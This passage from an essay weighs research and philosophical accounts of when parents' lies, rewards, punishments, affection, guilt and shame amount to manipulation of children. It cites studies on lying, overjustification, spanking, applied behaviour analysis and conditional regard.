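Studies of children don't depend on distant memories. The 2023 review describes a Singapore study in which 11- and 12-year-olds who reported more parental lies also lied more to their parents. In a Canadian study, six- to twelve-year-olds whose parents lied to them more also lied more in laboratory tests. These studies are better evidence that the correlation is real, but temperament and harshness could still explain it.

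*Observed Parental Lying and Prospective Associations with Child Lying* is probably the most informative study so far, because the researchers watched parents lie and followed the children for years. In a cohort of 801, they recorded what parents said to their three-year-olds during three laboratory tasks in which parents had to control the child's behaviour. Ninety-four percent of parents told at least one lie, though few lied often. The researchers then tested whether the children lied at four, and parents reported on emotional and behavioural problems at five and on callous, unemotional traits at nine.

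None of the four types of lie meant to influence children's behaviour predicted the children's lying at age four or problems at age five. False promises and exaggerated rewards were associated with fewer callous traits at age nine. I would not read much into this, since the researchers tested several kinds of lie against several outcomes, and finding one association by chance would be unsurprising.

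The absence of harm is stronger evidence, but it covers only the casual lies that parents tell while researchers are watching. A parent who threatens a child with the police every night could still be harming the child.

Only an experiment can show directly that a lie changes what a child does, and Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver published one as *Follow the liar* (2014). According to UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie*, they tested 186 children aged three to seven. An experimenter told about half of them that there was a huge bowl of candy in the next room, then quickly admitted this was a ruse to get them to come and play a game. The experimenter simply invited the others to play.

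In the game, the children sat with their backs to a series of toys and guessed each one from a sound, such as "Tickle me" for Elmo. The experimenter then played Beethoven's "Für Elise", which fits no toy, asked the child not to peek, and left for 90 seconds, supposedly to take a phone call. When the experimenter returned, they asked the child to tell the truth about whether the child had peeked.

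Among the five- to seven-year-olds who had not heard the candy lie, about 60 percent peeked, and about 60 percent of the peekers denied it. Among those who had heard it, nearly 80 percent peeked, and nearly 90 percent of the peekers denied it. Roughly 70 percent of the children in the lie group therefore both peeked and lied, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others. The lie made no difference to the three- and four-year-olds; The New Republic reports that about half of them lied either way.

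Hays and Carver's experiment is good evidence that a stranger's lie can make school-age children less honest towards that stranger a few minutes later. It is much weaker evidence about parents. The experimenter admitted the lie, which parents mostly don't do, and a child has years of other experience with a parent to weigh against one lie. Hays and Carver also couldn't tell whether the children were copying the adult or had decided they didn't owe a liar honesty.

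### What young children can detect

Despite the null result for preschoolers, research on selective trust, meaning how children choose whom to believe, suggests that small children do notice lies. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* reports that children can reliably tell lying from truth-telling by the age of four, and that they distrust people with a history of deception. Young children also consider whether a person has been honest with them personally (Medical Xpress, 2013).

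These abilities depend on the child finding out that something was false. A four-year-old can look in the cupboard and catch a parent who said there were no sweets, but she can't check whether the playground closes at five, whether the police come for children who hit their sisters, or whether her father has money in his wallet. Science News' *Telling kids lies may teach them to lie* suggests that even when three- and four-year-olds discover a falsehood, they may take it for a mistake rather than a lie. By 11 or 12, children know much more about their parents' lies. The 2023 review cites a study in which children of that age and their parents, questioned separately, gave consistent accounts of the lies the parents had told.

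Santa is an unusual case because nearly every child who believes in him eventually finds out. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Sinterklaas* concerns the Dutch saint who leaves presents in children's shoes. In it, Rianne Kok, who studies parental lying, says that between a third and a half of people recall being a little angry or sad when they learned the truth, but not for long. One in five recall briefly doubting whether they could still trust adults. Memory may have softened these accounts. Kok's research found no harmful effects, and she advises parents to do what feels right, but to consider telling the truth to a child who is losing sleep over Sinterklaas.

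One in five is still a lot for a lie that is supposed to be fun. It suggests that children do connect Santa with whether adults tell the truth, even if most soon decide that they do. The Santa lie also has advantages over others, such as a mother's false threat to call the police, because the child gets presents and can join in the secret once she learns the truth.

### Trust a child cannot withhold

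Lying to small children exploits trust that they cannot withhold, which is a reason against it even if it doesn't harm them later. An adult who believes a car dealer has at least decided to take the risk, but a four-year-old relies on her parents to tell her which berries are poisonous and whether the injection will hurt, and she couldn't stop relying on them even if she had reason to. Heyman and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, likewise give children's dependence and limited experience as reasons why lying to them has special moral significance.

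Research on selective trust strengthens this argument. Young children can be quite good at judging which strangers to trust, but this helps most when they have someone else to believe instead, and at home they often don't.

The argument may not hold where people don't expect honesty from each other. The anthropologist Penelope Brown observed Tzeltal-speaking Mayan farmers in Tenejapa, in southern Mexico, who often lied to their children. *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* mentions their stories about rabid animals, which kept children from wandering off the farm. The parents saw nothing wrong with this, because they thought everyone in the community expected people to lie at times out of self-interest. Where that is true, a lie may be more like a bluff at cards. But a three-year-old hasn't yet learned to expect lies, and so believes them.

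A better defence of some lies is that the child trusts her parents to look after her, and giving her accurate information is only part of that. Suppose a father sheltering from an air raid tells his three-year-old that the bangs are fireworks. The truth would terrify her, and she could do nothing with it. By the father's own standards, her terror would fit the situation, so the trickery account counts his lie as manipulation. But he does not seem to have betrayed her trust, and she would probably agree once she was old enough to understand.

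The defence works because the truth would hurt her badly, she couldn't use it, and no honest way of calming her would work as well for her father. Few everyday lies meet these conditions. Telling a child that her dead dog has gone to live on a farm comes closest, but she can grieve for a dog with her parents' help, and she may keep asking to visit it. Praising bad piano playing spares her some disappointment, but she could use the truth to play better, and an honest parent can usually find something to like. The Santa lie doesn't meet the conditions at all, since no child needs to believe in him. Still, it is mild, most children get over it quickly, and parents expect to give it up.

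Lies told to get a child to comply are the hardest to justify. The child at the playground could bear to hear that it is time for supper, and knowing this would be useful to her, since she will have to leave playgrounds for years. Heyman raises the concern in Live Science's *Parents Lie to Children Surprisingly Often* that lying may keep children from learning certain rules. A girl who leaves because the playground is "closing" hasn't learned to leave when supper is ready, so her parent will need the lie again tomorrow. The parent could instead insist openly and put up with the crying, or offer the biscuit and then give it to her.

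## When do rewards and punishments become manipulation?

A parent may change what a child wants without lying. A child who is promised a biscuit at the playground gate, and gets it every time for a year, may come to want different things from a child who is given explanations. The terms for describing this come from behaviourism, the research tradition associated with B. F. Skinner, which explains behaviour by its consequences.

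### How a schedule works

Suppose a father wants his five-year-old son to put his toys away before his bath. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes a behaviour more likely. If the boy tidies more often because he gets a sticker for it, the sticker is positive reinforcement. If he tidies more often because it stops his father nagging, the end of the nagging is negative reinforcement, since it removes something unpleasant. Punishment is a consequence that makes a behaviour less likely, such as losing the evening's cartoon for leaving toys on the floor. Consequences are classified by their effect, whatever the parent intended. If his father puts down the phone only to scold him, the boy may leave his toys out more often to get that attention, and then the scolding is reinforcement.

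A schedule is the rule for when the consequence follows. On a continuous schedule, the boy gets a sticker every evening he tidies. This usually establishes a habit fastest, but when the stickers run out, he notices on the first evening and may soon stop tidying. On a fixed schedule, he gets one after every fifth tidy evening, or only if his father finds the floor clear on Sunday, in which case he will probably tidy on Sundays. On a variable schedule, the number of tidy evenings between stickers changes unpredictably. He can then infer very little from a week without one, and he may go on tidying long after his father has stopped giving them.

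Parents often reward their children on variable schedules by accident. A father who gives in about one time in six when his son whines at the supermarket checkout is teaching him to keep whining. The boy is also training his father, who gets some peace each time he buys the sweets. The father isn't manipulating anyone, because he isn't trying to make his son whine.

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026) proposes a formula for how much a learner learns from each reward. It multiplies how promptly the reward (or a signal of it) follows the behaviour, how far the reward depends on the behaviour, how much the learner wants it at that moment, and how far the learner is still learning from surprises. The second factor is the chance of a reward after the behaviour minus the chance of one without it. If a boy gets a sticker on 90 percent of the evenings when he tidies up and 80 percent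 of the evenings when he doesn't, the difference is only 0.1, so the formula predicts that he will learn little, even if he loves stickers.

The hypothesis that the factors multiply still needs testing, but the separate factors are well established and matter for judging parents. Going without something makes a child want it more, so a parent can strengthen a reward by making it scarce. The formula also has no term for whether the child understands what is going on.

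### Offers and conditioning

Suppose a father tells his son, "If the toys are in the box by six, we'll have time for two stories." The boy can consider whether two stories are worth it and whether his father keeps his promises. He can also bargain for three. The offer doesn't teach him why anyone should tidy a room, but it gives him a reason he can assess, and he knows what his father wants from him.

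His father could instead say nothing, play his son's favourite song whenever the boy picks up a toy, and switch it off whenever he stops. After some months the boy might like tidying without being able to say why. Unlike the stories, which change what he gets for tidying, the song is meant to make him want to tidy more without his noticing.

If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, the song is manipulation. On Noggle's trickery account it probably isn't, because the father thinks tidying is worth wanting and is trying to get his son to want it. That seems the better verdict, since most people would find the song charming. Now suppose another father thinks football is the best thing in his daughter's week, but resents losing his Saturdays to it. He buys her ice cream after every piano lesson and never after a match, hoping she will drift away from football. By his own standards he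 is trying to make her want the wrong thing, so the ice cream is manipulation even though she enjoys it.

Whether an incentive is open also depends on the child's age. A five-year-old can understand "sometimes there'll be a sticker", so saying this makes a variable reward schedule reasonably open. An eighteen-month-old can't understand the explanation but still learns from the rewards.

### Rewards that put children off

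Even an openly offered reward can change what a child wants, sometimes in the opposite direction from the one the adult hoped for. In a classic experiment published in 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children, aged three to five, who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing. A second group drew and got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group got nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out during free play, with no certificates on offer. The children who had been promised a certificate spent 8.6 percent of their time drawing, compared with 16.7 percent for those who had received nothing and 18.1 percent for those who had been surprised.

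The surprised group got the same certificate and liked drawing as much as ever, so the damage came from drawing *in order to* get the certificate. Lepper and his colleagues called this overjustification. A child who draws for a prize comes to see drawing as something one does for prizes, and loses interest when there aren't any.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 such experiments in 1999. Rewards for taking part in an activity lowered the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing a task by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. With an effect of 0.40, a randomly chosen rewarded person would spend less time on the activity than a randomly chosen unrewarded person about 61 percent of the time. Rewards lowered people's stated interest by much less, 0.15 for taking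 part and 0.17 for finishing. Tangible rewards tended to do more damage with children than with college students.

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reviewed about 100 studies and reached a very different conclusion. They defended it in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996), writing that rewards do harm only under very limited conditions that are easy to avoid. Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001) that the earlier analysis was flawed and that Cameron's later ones appeared to repeat its errors.

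By then the two sides were closer than their language suggests. Cameron's group had also found that rewards reduce motivation when the task is already interesting and the reward is tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well the person does, as it was in the felt-tip experiment. They still disagreed about rewards for doing well, which Cameron's group found harmless or even helpful. Cameron's group also found that rewards increased later motivation for tasks that people find dull. Few children enjoy tidying to begin with, so this research gives the father with the toy box little reason to worry about using stickers. There is more reason to worry about paying a keen reader for each book.

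The effect also appears in children too young to reason much about their own motives. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 36 German toddlers with an experimenter who kept dropping objects like pens and paper balls and straining to reach them. When a toddler in the first group handed an object back, the experimenter said "For this, you get a cube" and gave the child a cube that worked a jingling machine. The experimenter thanked and praised children in the second group, and simply took the object from those in the third. After a child had helped five times, the experimenter stopped all rewards and praise and gave the child nine more chances to help, each of which meant leaving a musical toy.

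The toddlers who had earned cubes now helped 53 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent after praise and 89 percent after no response. Each group had only twelve children, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some of the drop may also reflect disappointment at the missing cube rather than a lasting loss of interest in helping. Still, 34 of the 36 children went on helping at least sometimes, and the two who stopped had both received cubes. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) extended the finding to sharing that requires the child to give something up.

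A mother who pays her son to draw, and so puts him off drawing, hasn't manipulated him. She has made a mistake, because she wanted to encourage him. But a parent who knows from the research that rewards can reduce a child's interest in an activity could use them to put the child off it. Suppose a father wants his daughter to stop playing the recorder. He offers her fifty pence for every practice, pays her for a month, and then stops, expecting her to stop practising too. Although he kept every promise and she knew exactly what she would get, he manipulated her, because he hid what the money was for.

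### Praise

Praise is also a reward, but it seems to work differently from a certificate. In the 1999 analysis, positive feedback raised later free-choice activity by 0.33, although the effect tended to be smaller for children than for college students. In Warneken and Tomasello's study, toddlers helped about as much after praise as after no response. The usual explanation is that a child can learn something from praise about what she has done. She can check "You kept going when the tower fell over" against her own memory, but from "good girl, just as I told you" she mostly learns that an adult is judging her.

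Taking Children Seriously treats any planned praise as suspect. On its view, approval isn't manipulative if it is spontaneous, and a parent who has to wonder whether a remark is coercive should assume that it is. It suggests that parents ask whether they would say the same thing to a friend or a boss.

Picturing your boss is a good way to catch a certain kind of gushing. As a general rule it excludes too much, because people plan sincere praise for adults all the time. A manager who notices that a shy new colleague thinks she is failing may spend ten minutes working out how to tell her that her report was good. If the report was good, she isn't manipulating her colleague. Equally, praise can bubble out of a parent and still be false. What matters on the trickery account is whether the parent believes the praise and is trying to give the child an accurate idea of how she did. (Praise that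 carries a threat of lost affection raises a further problem, which belongs with guilt and shame.)

### Physical punishment

Punishment is easier to classify than reward. Smacking is coercion rather than manipulation, because the child knows who did it and usually why, and if it works, it does so openly, by making disobedience painful. Research on its effects therefore helps establish whether it is harmful and whether it is useful, but not whether it is manipulative.

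*Exploring Factors Associated With Self‐Reported Parental Spanking and Hitting Out of Anger* (2026) reports that more than one in three American parents use corporal punishment. The most cited evidence on spanking, which usually means an open-handed smack on the bottom, is a meta-analysis from 2016. *Spanking and Child Outcomes* (Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor, 2024), a later presentation of that work, summarises 111 effect sizes covering 160,927 children and 17 outcomes, such as aggression and mental health problems. On average, spanking was significantly associated with worse results for 13 of the 17 outcomes and with better results for none. The overall average effect size was 0.33 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen child who had been spanked more would do worse than one who had been spanked less about 59 percent of the time.

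Critics of this research mostly accept the correlation but dispute the cause. Difficult children may be spanked more, just as they may be lied to more. Researchers can test this by accounting for how a child behaved at the start and seeing whether spanking predicts a change. *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking?* (2010) found 14 studies that did this. Seven of them combined ordinary spanking with harsher treatment, such as hitting with an object. In the other seven, the effects on later antisocial behaviour were small, mixed or not significant. Where they were significant, one standard deviation more spanking went with only 0.05 to 0.07 of a standard deviation more antisocial behaviour.

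That paper also ran the same kind of analysis on punishments such as grounding, and they looked harmful as well. Either grounding also makes children antisocial, or the statistical adjustment doesn't fully account for difficult children being punished more. The second explanation seems more likely, so the spanking figures may also overstate the harm.

Other meta-analyses also disagree with Gershoff's conclusions. *Physical punishment of children by US parents* describes one by Larzelere and Kuhn (2005), who concluded that a swat on the buttocks may be effective with two- to six-year-olds when milder discipline has failed. It also describes one by Ferguson, who called the long-term harms "trivial to small" and warned that exaggerating them could damage the credibility of parenting research.

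Researchers can't ethically assign parents to hit their children, so later work has looked for alternatives to experiments. *Physical punishment of children*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ by Heilmann, Holland and colleagues (2026), points to twin studies and methods borrowed from economics. Identical twins share their genes and their home, so neither can explain why the twin whom parents treat more harshly behaves worse. This comparison is better evidence than a plain correlation, but one twin may have been harder to manage from the start. The twin study cited in the editorial also measured harsh parenting in general, not physical punishment specifically.

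Heilmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 189 studies from 92 low- and middle-income countries, which found that physical punishment is associated with poor health, behaviour and schoolwork there, as it is in rich countries. That counts against the idea that physical punishment is harmless wherever it is normal. In a representative British sample, children whose parents had hit them early in life were 35 percent more likely to report at 14 that they had hit, pushed or shoved someone. Some of their other evidence is weaker. Countries that ban physical punishment have 31 percent less fighting among young people, but they differ from countries that allow it in many other ways. Three-quarters of physical abuse cases in a Canadian review began as punishment, but this doesn't show how often punishment turns into abuse.

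Heilmann and colleagues conclude that physical punishment is "universally harmful", which goes beyond the evidence because an average can't show that every smacked child is worse off. Hitting children probably makes their behaviour somewhat worse on average, though by less than the raw correlations suggest. The case for any lasting benefit is even weaker, so a parent deciding whether to smack doesn't need to know the exact size of the harm.

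### Applied behaviour analysis

Some of the most systematic rewards children receive come from therapists. Applied behaviour analysis uses reinforcement to teach skills and reduce behaviour that adults consider a problem, and autistic children are its best-known clients. In discrete trial training, a therapist breaks a skill into small steps and drills them. She might put a cup and a spoon in front of a four-year-old, say "touch the cup", guide his hand if he needs it, and give him a crisp the moment he gets it right. After a short pause, she repeats the exercise. Natural environment teaching uses something the child already wants, so the therapist may hold on to a toy train until he says or signs "train". In a token economy, the child earns tokens that he can exchange for a reward such as ten minutes with a tablet.

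Therapists often praise the child as they hand over a crisp or a token, so that praise becomes rewarding in itself. They also need the child to want the reward. A child who has a tablet all day won't work for it, so adults may allow it only during sessions.

Critics of applied behavior analysis, including many autistic adults, say that it manipulates what children want. The therapy's history supports them. Ivar Lovaas's 1987 study, which made it famous, gave young autistic children about forty hours of therapy a week and used slaps and shouting as well as rewards. Most practitioners no longer use slaps, but the critics' deeper objection is to the therapy's goals. A boy who flaps his hands to calm himself may learn to sit still and look people in the eye because adults have made the things he loves depend on it, without anyone asking whether he wants to change. The philosophers Daniel Wilkenfeld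 and Allison McCarthy argued in 2020 that the therapy infringes autistic children's autonomy, and that its supposed benefits often make this worse.

Practitioners reply that many of the children they see can't yet ask for a drink or say that something hurts, and that some injure themselves. Explaining won't help such a child now, but a reward might teach him to ask. They add that rewards shape every child's behaviour, and that theirs are at least planned and recorded, and parents can inspect them. The research on drawing isn't clearly evidence against their methods either. Cesarano reports that the undermining effect is close to zero in people with developmental disabilities, and few of the drilled skills are things the children already enjoyed.

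Many practitioners now also look for the child's assent. They watch for signs that he is willing to take part, and they stop or change course when he pulls away. This is an improvement, especially for a child who doesn't speak. But the therapist controls the rewards that make him willing. If the tablet appears only at the therapy table, his going there shows that he wants the tablet, not that he accepts what the sessions are doing to him.

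The critics' charge is much stronger against some goals than others, even if the cup, the crisps and the therapist's manner are identical. A boy who learns to sign "stop" gains a way to refuse things, including the therapy, and it is hard to imagine him objecting later. Training him to stop flapping his hands mostly makes other people more comfortable, and it takes away something he uses.

### Gentle methods can be manipulative

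A punishment can therefore be harsh without being manipulative. A father who takes away a week of cartoons because his son left one toy car on the floor is being harsh, and if the boy can't remember by Thursday what he did, the punishment is probably useless too. But the boy knows what his father wants and can complain about it.

Hiding the schedule doesn't settle whether a parent is manipulating a child either, as the tidying song shows. Concealment becomes serious when it keeps a child from resisting something she would resist if she understood it, as the girl with the recorder would. Children also resist good things, as four-year-old Jane resisted her toothbrush, but her mother could overrule her openly and didn't need to influence her secretly.

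Even an open offer can be manipulative if it exploits a need. A child who is offered two stories for tidying the floor can refuse and still have a decent evening. He can't if the offer is supper, or the return of the bear he can't sleep without. On the pressure account, the problem is that he can't reasonably refuse. A parent who takes the bear away in the afternoon so that he will be desperate for it by bedtime has created the need in order to exploit it. Threatening to let him go hungry goes beyond manipulation and is coercion.

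Parents can use rewards and punishments to manipulate a child without saying anything harsh. Suppose a girl's mother has left, and her father can't bear her questions about it. Whenever she asks, he answers vaguely and starts washing up. Whenever she talks about something else, he gives her a biscuit or puts on a cartoon. He never smacks her or lies to her, but within a few weeks she may well stop asking.

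## When does using affection, guilt or shame become manipulation?

Parents can influence a child by looking hurt, going quiet or pointing out who will be upset, without using rewards, smacks or lies. The psychologist Martin Hoffman sorted discipline into three kinds. In power assertion, parents use their control over what happens to the child, for example by smacking her or cancelling a cartoon. In love withdrawal, they show disapproval by turning cold, for example by refusing to speak to her. In induction, they point out how she has affected someone else, as in "He's crying because you took his digger."

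Hoffman reports in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000) that preschoolers complied in over 80 percent of conflicts with their parents, after the parent had tried two or three times on average. He cared more about what children do later, when no parent is there. When a parent explains to a girl that a boy is crying because of something she did, she feels some of his distress, and she also feels guilty for causing it. Hoffman argues that after enough incidents like this, the child will connect harming someone with feeling guilty even when no parent points it out.

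Krevans and Gibbs tested this theory in *Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline* (1996) with 78 children aged about eleven to fourteen, their mothers and their teachers. Children whose parents relied on induction rather than power assertion were more empathic, and the more empathic children were kinder and more helpful. Children's empathy could also influence how their parents discipline them, since parents may explain more to a child who already cares about the explanation.

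Whether it is good for a child to feel guilty depends on the kind of guilt. Eisenberg (2000) distinguishes guilt that mainly causes distress from regret over a wrong, in which a person accepts responsibility and wants to make amends. Induction is meant to produce regret. The girl did take the digger, the boy is upset, and she can give it back. If her guilt is roughly in proportion to what she did, it is warranted, and on Noggle's trickery account, a parent who makes her feel it isn't manipulating her.

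Love withdrawal threatens a child with losing something she can't do without, unlike a punishment such as an evening without cartoons. The threat also has nothing to do with the boy whose digger she took, since she could return it and still get the silent treatment, or win her mother back with an apology she doesn't mean. On the pressure account, this is a clear case of manipulation. It is often trickery too, because the silence suggests that the parent loves the child less, and for most parents that isn't true.

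A parent can be cold without using coldness to control a child. A father whose son has just bitten him may need ten minutes before he can be friendly. If he says "I'm cross, and I'll come and find you when I've calmed down", the boy knows that the coldness will end and that he doesn't have to earn his father's love back.

### Three ways to answer a refusal

Suppose a seven-year-old says she won't visit her grandfather on Sunday. He has been looking forward to seeing her, and her mother thinks he will be disappointed for an afternoon.

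Her mother could say, "Grandpa got the chess set out for you. He'll be sad if you don't come. What's putting you off?" This is induction. Everything her mother says is true, and a little guilt about letting him down would be warranted. The question also matters, because the girl may have a good reason for not wanting to go. Perhaps his dog jumps up at her, or he teases her about her reading. If so, she has less to feel guilty about, and her mother needs to deal with the problem before Sunday.

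Her mother could instead say, "You'll break Grandpa's heart. You're all he has to live for." She is still pointing out an effect on someone else, but she is trying to make her daughter feel far guiltier than she thinks a missed game of chess deserves, which is manipulation on the trickery account. Making the girl feel responsible for his loneliness in general would also be manipulation, because it began when his wife died. A mother who sincerely believed he had nothing else to live for would not be manipulating her daughter on this account, but she would still be placing a terrible burden on a seven-year-old.

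Or the mother could say "Fine, don't come", stop talking to her daughter, skip the goodnight kiss, and become warm again as soon as the girl agrees to go. She hasn't lied about Grandpa or made her daughter feel guilty about him, but the girl will now go to regain her mother's affection. The mother has replaced a good reason to visit, her grandfather's feelings, with a different one, which is one of the patterns Gorin counts as manipulation.

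The replacement may affect what sort of helper the girl becomes. In *Perceived Parental Conditional Regard*, Guy Roth (2008) asked college students how their parents had raised them and why they themselves helped people. Students who recalled affection that depended on their behaviour tended to help for self-oriented reasons, while those whose parents had supported their autonomy were more inclined to help for the other person's sake. If the same holds for children, a girl who visits to keep her mother's love may play chess with Grandpa and hardly notice whether he is enjoying it.

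### What psychologists measure

Researchers study these methods under two main names. One is psychological control, which Brian Barber defined in *Parental psychological control* (1996) as control that "constrains, invalidates, and manipulates children's psychological and emotional experience and expression". He contrasted it with behavioural control, such as setting a bedtime or asking where a teenager is going. Researchers usually take psychological control to include inducing guilt, withdrawing love, making a child anxious, and dismissing what she thinks or feels.

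Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2010), in *A theoretical upgrade of the concept of parental psychological control*, quote items from Barber's questionnaire, the most widely used one. Young people rate how well each statement describes a parent:

- "changes the subject, whenever I have something to say"
- "blames me for other family members' problems"
- "is less friendly with me if I do not see things her/his way"

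Other questionnaires cover a wider range of behaviour. The Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Psychological Control and Autonomy Granting* (2010) includes an item about parents saying that you shouldn't argue with adults. That may be a bad rule, but a parent who states it is being quite open.

Conditional regard is a narrower concept, in which a parent gives more affection when a child complies or withdraws it when she does not. The standard questionnaire covers schoolwork, sport, helping others and controlling one's emotions. One item is "I would lose much of my father's affection if I did poorly at school". Another is that the respondent's mother would show more affection than usual if the respondent were helpful and considerate.

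These questionnaires don't directly measure manipulation as philosophers understand it. Barber's definition of psychological control contains the word "manipulates", so finding that such control is harmful can't show that it is manipulative. Most accounts of manipulation also depend on what the influencer is trying to do, whereas researchers define conditional regard by what the child perceives. So a father who is just tired on the evenings when bad marks arrive could score high, while a mother who steers her son without his noticing could score low.

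The second case is a real possibility, because these methods can be hard to see. Soenens and Vansteenkiste point out that a child can see the connection when a parent threatens to take away a privilege over unfinished homework, but that a parent can show disappointment through small non-verbal cues. A boy would find it much harder to complain about a sigh than about losing his tablet for a week.

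### Compliance at a price

Assor, Roth and Deci ran the best-known studies of whether conditional regard works and what emotional harm it does (*The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*, 2004). They expected it to produce introjection, in which a person takes on someone else's demand without accepting its value and then pressures themselves to meet it. A boy who has introjected "be good at football" goes to training even when his father is away, because he would feel worthless if he didn't.

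In one study, 110 university students recalled how much each parent's affection had depended on the student's behaviour in four areas. They also reported how often they now behaved as their parents had wanted, whether they felt an inner compulsion to do so, and how they felt about their parents.

Students who recalled more conditional regard behaved somewhat more as their parents had wanted, but the correlations were small, at 0.15 to 0.32 for sport, helping and controlling emotions, and close to zero for schoolwork. The correlations with inner compulsion were mostly larger, reaching 0.53 for mothers whose affection had depended on the child being helpful. Conditional regard also correlated with resentment, at 0.36 to 0.51 for mothers and 0.13 to 0.46 for fathers, depending on the area. Students who recalled more conditional regard reported no greater sense of choice about what they did,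 and in some areas they reported less.

The method was associated with a little compliance and a good deal of resentment. Assor and colleagues note that these students were already adults and still felt compelled rather than free. This is their reply to the argument that the inner pressure is a stage, and that people come to share their parents' values later.

Like the figures on parents' lies, the resentment figures may be too high, because students who have fallen out with their parents may remember more coldness. The other study partly avoids this problem by using reports from both 124 mothers and their daughters at university. The mothers described how far their own parents' affection had depended on schoolwork, and the daughters described their mothers' affection in the same way. Mothers who recalled conditional regard from their own mothers were more likely to have daughters who said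 the same of them (a correlation of 0.21), and the correlation was stronger for conditional regard from the mothers' fathers (0.36). These mothers also had lower self-esteem. They seem to have passed on a method that had hurt them, though inherited temperament could explain some of the resemblance.

### Warmth that depends on compliance

Haines and Schutte (2022), in *Parental conditional regard*, combined 31 samples totaling 11,404 participants. Conditional regard correlated modestly with introjection (0.33), self-esteem that depends on meeting standards (0.29) and symptoms of depression (0.22). It also had a modest negative correlation (−0.24) with the quality of close relationships, mostly with parents.

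Withdrawing affection correlated 0.40 with depressive symptoms, while giving extra affection correlated only 0.07, too little to distinguish from zero. Extra affection correlated more strongly with introjection, at 0.33 compared with 0.20 for withdrawal. Both were about equally linked to self-esteem that depends on success. The depression comparison rests on only three correlations for each type, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

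If the pattern holds, the warmer method is better at getting a child to adopt a demand as her own, perhaps because she resents it less. That makes it kinder than the silent treatment, but not clearly less manipulative. A girl whose mother goes cold at least knows that something is wrong, while one who gets a long cuddle whenever she hides her anger may happily conclude that she is most lovable when she isn't cross.

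Still, parents can reasonably be more affectionate after a child has done something kind. A father who hugs his son for sharing a cake is showing that he is pleased, and the boy can enjoy the hug without thinking he would be less loved if he had eaten it all. It becomes a problem when the boy gets so little affection on ordinary days that he needs the extra, or when his father holds affection back to make him work for it. The questionnaires don't separate these cases well, which may partly explain why the links with extra affection are weaker for depression.

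### Does the parent change the child, or the child the parent?

Almost all of these figures are correlations measured at one point in time. Haines and Schutte acknowledge that a child's signs of depression may lead her parents to show conditional regard, and that genes may affect both.

Long-term studies can partly separate the two directions. They test whether the parent's behaviour predicts a later change in the child, as the better studies of spanking do, and also whether the child's problems predict a later change in the parent. Martin Pinquart's 2017 meta-analysis of research on aggression and rule-breaking found that psychological control predicted increases in these problems and that the problems also predicted increases in control. Otterpohl and colleagues (2021) followed two groups of nearly 200 teenagers, and Haines and Schutte cite their work as evidence that conditional regard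 and children's characteristics influence each other.

This design doesn't rule out a common cause that changes over the same period. In exploratory analyses in *The Development of Maternal Psychological Control* (Trang and Yates, 2022), mothers in riskier neighbourhoods reported becoming more psychologically controlling towards sons, and less so towards daughters. A dangerous neighbourhood might make a mother more controlling and her son more unhappy, even if her control did him no harm.

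A 2020 study by Assor and other colleagues avoids one of these problems by assessing mothers' leanings towards conditional regard before their children were born, when the children couldn't yet have provoked them. These leanings predicted how helplessly the children coped with failure as preschoolers. But children share half their mother's genes, so an inherited tendency to take failure badly could still explain both the mothers' leanings and the children's helplessness.

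The evidence therefore supports some effect of parents on children, though probably a smaller one than the simple correlations suggest. A better test, which Haines and Schutte propose, would train some parents to make their affection less conditional and compare their children with those of untrained parents. Until someone does that on a large scale, the case against love withdrawal rests on both the kind of pressure it is and the harm it does.

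### Guilt and shame in East Asian families

Shaming a child may not mean the same thing in every family. The anthropologist Heidi Fung, who observed families in Taipei in the 1990s, described parents who shamed toddlers over small misdeeds, often half in play, to teach them to notice how others saw them. A child may take "shame on you" as ordinary teaching if a smiling grandmother says it several times a day, but she is more likely to take it as rejection if she hears it only when her father is furious.

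Some psychologists, including Rudy and Halgunseth in 2005, have argued that psychological control does less harm where people put family obligations before individual wishes, and may sometimes do good. Others have found that it is associated with worse outcomes in such places too. *The Two Facet Model of Parental Psychological Control* (2026) cites studies of Chinese adolescents in which psychological control accompanied lower self-esteem and more depression and anxiety.

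That paper traces part of the disagreement to the questionnaires, which mix emotional manipulation with intrusiveness. Emotional manipulation is pressuring a child through guilt, shame or lost affection. Intrusiveness is interfering in matters that aren't rightly the parent's to decide, and cultures differ about which matters those are. A teenager in one country may resent a parent who tracks her phone, while a teenager in another feels cared for. The item about a parent being "less friendly" when a child disagrees measures both at once. The researchers therefore asked 354 students aged 13 to 16 at a middle school in Seoul about 25 areas of their lives to find out what they regarded as intrusive, and measured emotional manipulation separately. Both scales correlated with the older questionnaires but showed different patterns from each other.

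One paper counts a parent's behaviour as psychological control only if it is both manipulative and intrusive. In its example, a parent tells a child who has hit someone that the hitting hurts the parent's feelings. This is emotional pressure, but it isn't intrusive, since any parent should stop a child from hitting. The distinction is useful for comparing cultures, but a parent can manipulate a child for a legitimate purpose. The parent in the example would have done better to talk about the feelings of the child who got hit.

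Relying on a child's sense of what is intrusive also has a weakness, because parents shape that sense. A girl who has been taught that her parents should choose her friends won't call it intrusive when they do. Her acceptance may reduce conflict and perhaps distress, but it doesn't settle whether they should choose her friends.

Values also differ within a single culture. Dizon and Alampay (2024) found that the link between psychological control and later adjustment among urban adolescents depended on family obligation. National averages can hide such differences between families.

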